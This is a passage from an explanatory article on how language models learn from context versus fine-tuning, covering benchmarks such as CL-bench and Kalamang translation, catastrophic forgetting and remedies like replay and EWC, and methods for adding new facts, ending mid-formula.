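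The gap was smaller with a richer set of facts. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. The articles might say that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals) and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), and the test would then ask whether gruds are rony. Reading the articles in context worked moderately better than fine-tuning on them, both for such deductions and for reversed statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, probably because related facts in other articles gave the model another way to infer the answer. When the articles gave only a category's parent, reading had almost no advantage.

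A model with the documents in context can work out their consequences when a question requires it. Fine-tuning makes the trained statements more likely, but not reliably the statements that follow from them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore had a model read the documents and write out rephrasings, reversals and inferences, then added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did much better, and in many cases it outperformed the model with the documents in context. So a model can store knowledge flexibly in its weights, but the consequences have to be worked out first, which takes extra computing.

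Learning from context also had weaknesses. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some questions, including the deductions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words considerably lowered the larger model's score from context. In another experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Learning from context worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but only fine-tuning kept improving much as more were added. All these results come from one family of models, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test newer models that reason at length before answering.

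### Kalamang from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, and almost none of it appears in the text that models train on. But a linguist has published a 500-page grammar and a dictionary. *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2024) used this material to test whether a model could learn to translate from a reference book.

"A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book" scored translations between English and Kalamang with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a correct one. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials as the models scored 51.6 into English and 57.0 into Kalamang, while the best scores by language models were 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the grammar book in its context window, translated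 into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out several problems with these comparisons. Each translation direction had only 50 test sentences, which were short and easy. The person translating these sentences could have learned from them along the way. Google also had this person, who was not fluent, rate both the model's translations and their own.

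A grammar contains both explanations of the rules and example sentences with translations. To find out which of these the model had learned from, Aycock and colleagues separated them and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash in various combinations. They used chrF++, a stricter version of the score that takes word order into account, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Material in the context window | Length in words (approximate) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
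|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of the improvement in translation. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and made no difference for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to the additional Kalamang words in the explanations. Across their tests, scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. They found a similar pattern for Nepali and Guarani, two languages that do appear in models' pretraining data.

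Fine-tuning was competitive with putting the material in the context window when the model suited the task. A translation model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned for an hour on the book's example sentences, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in context. Into English it scored 28.6, almost 6 points lower. But fine-tuning Gemini itself on the sentences gave worse results than putting them in its context window. Lampinen and colleagues later found the same pattern with artificial facts.

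Grammatical information did help with a more suitable task. When Aycock and colleagues added a summary of the language's features, such as word order, to the examples, Gemini became up to 3 points better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. They tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama model, so a newer model might get more out of the explanations.

### Invented laws, programming languages and manuals

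Much of what people read for work consists of rules and explanations rather than examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such material. "CL" stands for context learning. The similarly named Continual Learning Bench instead tests whether systems improve over a series of tasks.

In one test, models had to solve 1,899 tasks based on 500 bodies of material that experts had written or adapted, spending about 20 hours on each body. The material included the laws of a fictional country, a programming language with its own syntax, manuals for new products, and experimental data. Everything a model needed was in its context window, so it didn't have to search. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result among ten models, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the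 material, so nearly all its success came from reading the material.

The scoring is strict. An answer has to meet every one of a task's requirements, and there are 16.6 of them on average. If a model met each requirement independently with probability $q$, its solving rate would be about $q^{16.6}$, and

$$0.917^{16.6} \approx 0.237$$

A model could therefore meet almost 92% of the requirements and still solve only 23.7% of the tasks, so a model can score low even when it has learned most of the material. The 92% figure isn't an estimate of GPT-5.1's rate, because real requirements aren't independent and their number varies from task to task.

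In one task, models had the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for a program to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind. The user also told the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative program left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance described in the documentation and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The model met two of the four requirements.

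The supplied text almost always contained the information needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to that text, and found only 0.4% that a reader could not derive from it. Yet twelve methods for using the text better gained little over giving the model all of it. According to Dou and colleagues, 55% of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring relevant material and 62% involved misapplying it; some answers did both. Weaker models ignored more of the material but misapplied it about as often.

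Models did best when the text stated a rule and they only had to find and apply it. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematics. Models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or reason inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. This weakness matters for learning a job, because a new employee has to work out many things that no manual states.

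Workplace information is also less tidy than a manual. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion to CL-bench, with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, compares recent models on both tests. Hy4-preview did best, with 27.6% on CL-bench and 21.5% on the companion test, while GLM-5.2 scored 20.9% and 12.3%. Tencent, which developed Hy4-preview, also helped create both tests. The comparison doesn't include the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

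### Training a model to learn from what it reads

Using a document is partly a skill that training can improve. The AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and game manuals, and changed the names and numbers in them. One model had answered questions about a well-known standard perfectly from memory, but it scored almost nothing after the standard was changed. The team had other models write questions about the altered documents and answer them. It kept a question only if the answering model met at least 60% of the requirements with the document and at most 30% without it.

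Fine-tuning on about 10,000 such examples raised the CL-bench score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the score of the 2.4-trillion-weight model that had supplied the answers. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning reached only 16.9%. The team had chosen its documents to cover 16 of CL-bench's 18 subcategories, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar material. But the fine-tuned model also improved on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-1, where its score rose from 47.4% to 63.8%. It became slightly worse at recalling facts from memory.

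*Context-CoT* (2026) reports a smaller gain with a similar approach, from 9.06% to 12.85% for a model with 4 billion weights. Most of the gain came from training on reasoning that starts from the document, since training on the answers alone added little. As with the meta-learning methods of the 2010s, slow changes to the weights made later learning faster.

### Accuracy in long contexts

Every model whose results Dou and colleagues break down by input length solved fewer tasks as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell the most, by more than 20 percentage points between the shortest inputs and the longest. Length might not explain the whole drop, because longer material may also be harder for other reasons. Lampinen and colleagues had to leave out seven-eighths of their largest document sets when testing models in context, partly because the models did worse with more text.

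Newer models handle long contexts much better. In August 2026, a reporter for 光子星球 gave Hy4-preview, which has a million-token window, the three volumes of *The Three-Body Problem* and a company's annual report, about 930,000 tokens in total (*腾讯混元Hy4 preview首发实测*, 2026). In nine minutes, the model correctly listed eight passages on one of the novels' main ideas, with their chapters. The trilogy is famous, so the model may have already known some of this. In November, the finished version of Hy4 scored 88.86 for very long contexts on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, up 41 points from the preview (快科技, *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 77.80, up 33 points from its predecessor.

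Dou and colleagues caution that long-context tests mostly measure whether a model can find and understand information. A model that does well on them may still be unable to apply a new body of rules. CL-bench's inputs average only about 10,000 tokens, so its low scores can't be due to length alone.

### The size of six months of work

Patel describes the most ambitious case for learning from context in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say a new employee takes six months to become productive. If a model could fit a record of those six months into its context window, it might become productive without any change to its weights.

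Patel's own rate of 2,000 words an hour gives a rough idea of how much text that is. At 40 hours a week and about four tokens for every three words,

$$26 \times 40 \times 2{,}000 \times \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 2.8 \text{ million tokens}$$

The memory needed depends on the model. Tencent's open model Hy3 has 80 layers, 8 key-value sets per layer and 2 bytes per number, according to 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026). Each key or value has 128 numbers. The formula for the KV cache gives

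$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

which is the same as for Llama-3-70B. Six months of language would need about 900 gigabytes, half as much again as Hy3's 295 billion weights. It would also be 11 times as long as Hy3's window of 256,000 tokens, which has room for less than three weeks.

An AI agent could easily read and write more text than a person. At 50 tokens a second, it would process 187 million tokens in the same 1,040 working hours.

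| Six months of work | Tokens | Cache on Hy3 | Cache on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language at a person's pace | 2.8 million | 0.9 terabytes | 2.5 gigabytes |
| Agent at 50 tokens a second | 187 million | 61 terabytes | 167 gigabytes |

The last column uses DeepSeek's 890 bytes per token. Neither row counts images or video, which would add a lot for someone who works with a screen.

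Computing is a separate cost. Hy3 has 64 attention heads per layer, so comparing keys and mixing values for a new token takes about

$$4 \times 128 \times 64 \times 80 \approx 2.6 \text{ million operations}$$

for each earlier token. The rest of the network takes about 42 billion operations per new token, two for each of the 21 billion weights that Hy3 uses at a time. Attention therefore costs more than everything else once the context passes 16,000 tokens. At 2.8 million tokens, it would cost over 170 times as much as the rest. Processing the whole text from the start is even more sensitive to length, because doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

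### Whether longer windows could be enough

People who expect longer windows to solve the problem can point to rapid falls in the storage, computing and money they require. DeepSeek's cache is small enough that storing six months of one person's language is no longer a serious obstacle. Newer forms of attention reduce computing by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones. Reusing a stored cache also lowers the price. Tencent charged 6 yuan per million tokens of new input to Hy4-preview but 0.3 yuan if the cache already existed. An agent that took 1,000 steps a day with a full window of a million tokens would pay 300 yuan a day for reused input instead of 6,000.

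A system may not need to keep everything in the window. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave agents twelve hours to improve software projects with a budget of 128,000 tokens of context. Systems that actively managed what stayed in the window kept improving throughout, while the basic system stopped improving within two hours. The experiment tested only one model, with 27 billion weights, on ten tasks, and it ran for far less than six months.

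Patel doubts that an ever-growing cache can work. He argues that people compress what they learn, and that compression helps them generalize. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues only partly support this. Plain fine-tuning, which stores material in the weights, usually generalized worse than reading the material in the context window. Fine-tuning that included the model's own inferences often generalized better, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model works out before its weights change.

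His objection about size is more convincing when a model has to learn from many users at once. Six months of language from a thousand people would come to 2.8 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 2,800 times. Even DeepSeek's compact cache would take up 2.5 terabytes for that much text.

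## Why training on new material erases old abilities

Training a neural network on something new can quickly destroy what it learned earlier. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, makes it difficult to train what a thousand users teach an assistant into its weights if a context window cannot hold it all.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes the experiment. The network first learned to answer all 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then trained on the 17 that include a two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15.

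People forget more gradually than AI systems do. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones, which faded only slowly.

### A network with two weights

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows the cause. It has two weights and predicts $\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the correct answer is 1, which the weights (1, 0) produce exactly. In task B, the input is (1, 1) and the correct answer is 3. The network predicts 1, so its error is −2, and the gradient of half the squared error is

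$$(\hat{y} - y)\,(x_1, x_2) = -2 \times (1, 1) = (-2, -2)$$

A step of size 0.5 adds 1 to each weight and moves them to (2, 1). The network now answers task B correctly, since 2 + 1 = 3. But on task A it predicts 2 instead of 1.

The weights (1, 2) would solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity. But the gradient for task B contains no information about task A. Changing either weight would reduce the error on B equally, so the gradient step changed both, even though A depends only on the first weight.

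In a real network, most weights serve many tasks at once. French points out that this sharing also allows a network to generalize to new examples. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal patterns overlap less, but they also made the network worse at generalizing.

Researchers call this problem the stability-plasticity trade-off. A learner needs plasticity to take in new material and stability to keep the old. Freezing both weights in the example would keep all the old material but prevent any learning, while the ordinary gradient step learns the new material and loses the old. The weights (1, 2) show that a network can sometimes learn the new material and keep the old, if training can find the right weights.

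### Two memory systems in the brain

In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by dividing learning between two systems. *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation* summarizes their theory, called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores each experience quickly, as a pattern of activity distinct even from those of similar experiences. The neocortex learns slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which capture what experiences have in common. During sleep and other quiet periods, the hippocampus reactivates stored experiences so that the neocortex can absorb new ones gradually, mixed with old ones.

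Recordings from animals support part of this theory. When an animal rests, its hippocampus repeats activity patterns from when it was moving, but faster, according to *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*. The theory also explains how someone can immediately learn a fact about her own dog without changing her beliefs about dogs in general, an example from *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function*.

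But the division between fast and slow systems is not that strict. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes that the neocortex can absorb a new memory quickly when it fits something already learned, and that some memories may depend on the hippocampus permanently. Artificial networks show a similar effect. French cites a study in which catastrophic interference disappeared after pretraining on random samples from a highly structured domain.

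The theory also predicts that mixing subjects should work better than studying them one at a time. That is true for some material, but *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that people do better with one subject at a time when a short rule governs the task. People can also show catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found it in some conditions of a movement task.

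The brain may also protect individual connections. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things, and reversing that growth erases the skill. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) bases one of the best-known remedies for forgetting on this mechanism.

### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

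In replay, the developer mixes old examples into the new training data so that each update takes both into account. The hippocampus is thought to do something similar. In the two-weight example, the error on task A would pull the first weight back toward 1, and repeated steps on both tasks would converge on (1, 2). Replay takes extra storage and computing, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that these requirements grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Old data can also be private, and anyone fine-tuning another company's model usually lacks its pretraining data.

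Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, replaces the old examples with a measure of how much each weight mattered to them. While the network trains on task B, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $a_i$ is the value that weight $w_i$ had after task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which approximates how sharply the loss on task A rises when that weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more for task A.

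In the example, $F$ is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. EWC therefore holds the first in place and lets the second do all the learning. A plain penalty that holds both weights equally learns neither task properly:

| Training on task B | Weights | Answer to A (correct: 1) | Answer to B (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| One ordinary step | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
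| Equal penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | (1.67, 0.67) | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| EWC, or replay of task A | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when a network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. With an equal penalty on changes to every weight, the network could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned many tasks in sequence, and its errors grew only modestly. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play in each game as 1 point. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1 because the agent forgot each game as it learned the next. With EWC, it learned to play several. The agent also had a separate replay memory for each game and a few game-specific weights, so this result was not due to the penalty alone.

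*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that reuses the original paper's title, confirms that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. EWC needs no stored examples, but it needs two extra numbers per weight, or 64 billion for Olmo 3. The developer also has to calculate $F$ from the old data while that data is still available.

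### Separate weights, adapters and memory slots

Another approach is to freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. This can prevent nearly all forgetting, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), but the model grows with every task, and what it learns in one helps less with others. The software also has to work out which set of weights to use for each request.

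Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper version. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly, but the model can still lose old abilities while the add-on is in use.

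How much LoRA reduces forgetting depends on the task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models trained on 20 billion tokens of code with LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 for full fine-tuning. For mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA causes less forgetting even when models learn the new task equally well with both methods, but that it can cause more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added an EWC-like penalty to LoRA's weights, which preserved about four percentage points of the model's earlier performance but made it learn less or more slowly.

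Sparse memory fine-tuning changes even fewer weights. It requires a model with memory layers, which are large tables of slots, only some of which the model reads for each input. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of such a model still causes catastrophic forgetting. Its method compares how often the new data and a body of general text use each slot, then updates only the slots most specific to the new data. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and found little forgetting on question-answering tasks, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. The balance between learning and retention varied from task to task.

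### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning anything new. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is a separate problem from forgetting. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested it by training a network on thousands of tasks of equal difficulty. Each task was to tell two kinds of pictures apart, such as cats and houses, and the network only had to do well on the current one. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it was learning no better than a network with no hidden layers.

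In one experiment, a network learned 100 classes of images, five at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it started to fall behind after 40 classes and ended up 5% less accurate. A simulated ant trained by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million training steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt to walk. Many units in these networks had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become redundant.

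Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, works like ordinary training but also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random starting values at each step, so the network always has some fresh units. This prevented the loss of learning ability in the image experiments and largely prevented it in the ant experiment. BBF, the Atari agent, uses a related method, periodically moving its weights partway back to random values.

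The paper concludes that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness, but its results are less clear-cut, since weight decay without added randomness kept the picture-pair network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The experiments left out language models because running enough of them would have cost too much.

### Size, spare capacity and self-generated replay

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forgetting depends on how full a model already is. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights has room for about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers pretrained one such model on 17,000 tokens per weight and another on only 20, then taught both Spanish while penalizing changes to what they already knew. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily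 trained model had almost no spare capacity, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Forgetting may therefore matter most for small, heavily trained models, some of which train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, compared with 172 for Olmo 3.

When a model has spare capacity, replay works well even without the original data. A language model can generate text like its training data, so Marek and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model to write the replay material. They then penalized the model when its predictions on this text differed from the copy's. A Llama model with about a billion weights, given only the marker that opens a document, produced the beginnings of a medical paper, a fairy tale and a computer program. With this replay, the model learned to write Verilog, a language for designing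 computer chips, and lost almost none of its general knowledge.

Replay also allowed faster training. Without it, Marek and colleagues could reduce forgetting by lowering the learning rate, but training then took many more steps. In a separate comparison, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer and taught them only one new thing.

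### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When performance on the new task was equal, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a lot.

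Shenfeld and colleagues found that one quantity, measured only on the new task $\tau$, predicts the damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The average KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities $\pi$ have moved from the original ones, $\pi_0$. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

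The image network's task was to label a picture of an even digit with any even digit, so 2 was a correct label for a "4". Supervised training pushes the network toward whichever correct label someone chose in advance. Reinforcement learning changes the network less because it rewards correct labels that the network already gives.

However, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original answers and trained on those. Lai and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested learning from wrong answers separately from training on the model's own attempts, and only training on its own attempts reduced forgetting.

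*Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model given supervised training on four branches of mathematics in turn lost an average of 42.4 points from its best scores on the earlier branches. After successive rounds of reinforcement learning on three kinds of agent tasks, the loss was about 1.5 points. This difference may not come from the training method alone, because the tasks also differed and a Llama model lost only 4.4 points in the same mathematics training.

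One remedy adds to each new example a description of a familiar procedure, such as isolating the variable in an equation. This cut the Qwen model's loss to 7.1 points, but its average across the four branches was 25.1%, below the 26.3% it scored before any of this training.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

Some of what looks like forgetting may leave old learning in place. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned it very quickly, so some of the old learning must have survived. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the first steps of new training often disrupt how a language model applies its knowledge to a task, but not the knowledge itself. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) places this disruption between the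 model's internal representations and its output layer, which would explain why the damage is reversible.

Zheng and colleagues reduced this kind of forgetting by freezing the model's bottom layers. But in *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that freezing the bottom layers of a Qwen model while training it on Korean text made both the forgetting and the learning worse.

Han and colleagues traced much of the damage to tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A language model has separate output weights for each token. Whenever a different token is correct, training adjusts the absent token's weights to make it slightly less likely. When the model trains on Korean text, many English tokens get only these downward adjustments.

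The pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimizer, enlarges them. It divides each weight's average gradient $\hat{m}$ by the gradient's typical size $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$, plus a small constant:

$$\text{step} = \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

If the gradient is always $10^{-7}$ and $\epsilon$ has its usual value of $10^{-8}$, the step is 91% of the learning rate $\eta$, almost as large as for a weight with a strong gradient. Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output weights alone, which shrinks that step to 0.1% of $\eta$. The output weights for tokens that do appear in the new text have larger gradients and can still change.

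Experiments tested this change to the output weights in eight settings, with models of 160 million to 12 billion weights learning Korean. In the seven settings where training was stable, it reduced forgetting by 39 to 68%. The models learned no less on average, although some individual runs did. Adding 1% replay raised the reduction to 80% for the Qwen model. Repairing the same weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, so the change has to happen during training.

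The fix helps much less when the new text uses familiar words. For English instructions, it removed only 6 to 15% of the forgetting, because most of the forgetting came from weights elsewhere in the network. The fix also complicates the evidence for LoRA, because LoRA normally leaves the output weights frozen. When Han and colleagues trained those weights too, at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting increased 23-fold.

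Han and colleagues also found a limit to the advantage of large models. The 12-billion-weight model forgot very little after 40 million tokens of Korean, but when they continued a run to 160 million tokens, the increase in its loss on old text grew from 0.044 to 0.076.

### Sutton's claim of a cure

Richard Sutton, one of Dohare's co-authors, believes that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to a summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The published experiments don't test this. The picture-pair experiment didn't measure whether the network still remembered earlier pairs. In the 100-class experiment, the network kept training on the old classes, which is a complete form of replay.

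Continual backpropagation directs some new learning into little-used units, which could spare the units that old tasks depend on. But it changes all the other weights by ordinary gradient steps. In the two-weight example, it would take the same step from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and get task A wrong. Preventing this would require something more, such as a way to identify the weights that old tasks rely on.

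Self-generated replay is better evidence that forgetting can be avoided, at least in a model with spare capacity. But Marek and colleagues warn that a long series of tasks could cause other problems, including loss of plasticity. A deployed assistant would face such a series if its weights changed with every job.

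## Adding new facts by fine-tuning, editing or retrieval

A deployed assistant sometimes has to learn a single new fact. Suppose a shipbuilder called Halden Marine replaces its chief executive, Peter Voss, with Ines Okafor a month after the assistant's model finished training. A developer can fine-tune the model on the announcement, edit the few weights that link the company to Voss, or leave the weights unchanged and have the software look up the announcement. The update fully succeeds only if the model names Okafor when asked, uses the fact to answer other questions, and keeps the rest of its knowledge.

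### Fine-tuning and false answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects a model when the training data include facts it lacks (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S many factual questions, collected 170 answers to each, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions, so the score measured how well it could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

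The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the rest and lowered the score. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Learning one announcement among thousands of familiar examples would barely lower it.

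The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown to the model. Accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly was 95.6% if training stopped early but 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that such training teaches a model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. Changing the answers in the unknown examples to "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy, but the model then learns no new facts.

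They tested only one model, but others have found similar effects. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of the people it had learned about in pretraining, and replay only partly helped. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, the model might start naming Okafor as the head of other companies.

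### The reversal curse

A model fine-tuned on "Halden Marine's chief executive is Ines Okafor" may be able to name the company's chief executive but not the company that Okafor runs. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a fictional piece of music. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description before the name. The model produced the right name from a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the model was given the description, so it hadn't learned the reverse even weakly.

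The same asymmetry appears with real people. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of the celebrities it was asked about, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Training to protect people's privacy may have lowered the second figure. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

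The training objective explains much of this. Next-token training on the sentence about Halden Marine raises the probability of "Ines Okafor" after the company's name, but doesn't directly raise the probability of "Halden Marine" after Okafor's name. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 4B still scored near zero on reversals after ordinary training, even when the data showed other facts in both directions.

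They then hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them, which raised its accuracy on invented celebrities to 45.0%. If the hidden parts never included the name that the test asked for, accuracy was zero. The model's internal activity also suggested that it had stored each fact and its reverse separately. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names left intact, which also supplies the missing direction.

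### Rewriting a small corpus into a large one

A famous fact appears on the internet in thousands of wordings, while a new fact may appear in one press release. Synthetic continued pretraining makes up for this by having a language model rewrite a small set of documents many times, then training on the rewritten text with the ordinary next-token objective.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) turned 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens. Their program first lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then prompts GPT-4 to explain how each pair or group of three is related, according to the document. For the Halden Marine announcement, GPT-4 might write one text on Okafor and the company and another on Okafor and Voss. These texts would mention the names in different orders, which also helps with reversals.

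After this training, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about the documents without access to them, up from 39.5%. Training on the original documents alone lowered its accuracy. Simple paraphrases helped less than the texts about relationships, and adding more paraphrases improved accuracy only slowly.

Rewriting adds no information, but it can spell out what follows from the documents, which also improved fine-tuning in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. A mathematical model by Yang, Band and colleagues shows how much rewriting this takes. If each rewriting has a chance $a$ of stating a particular deducible fact, the chance that at least one of $t$ rewritings does so is

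$$1-(1-a)^t$$

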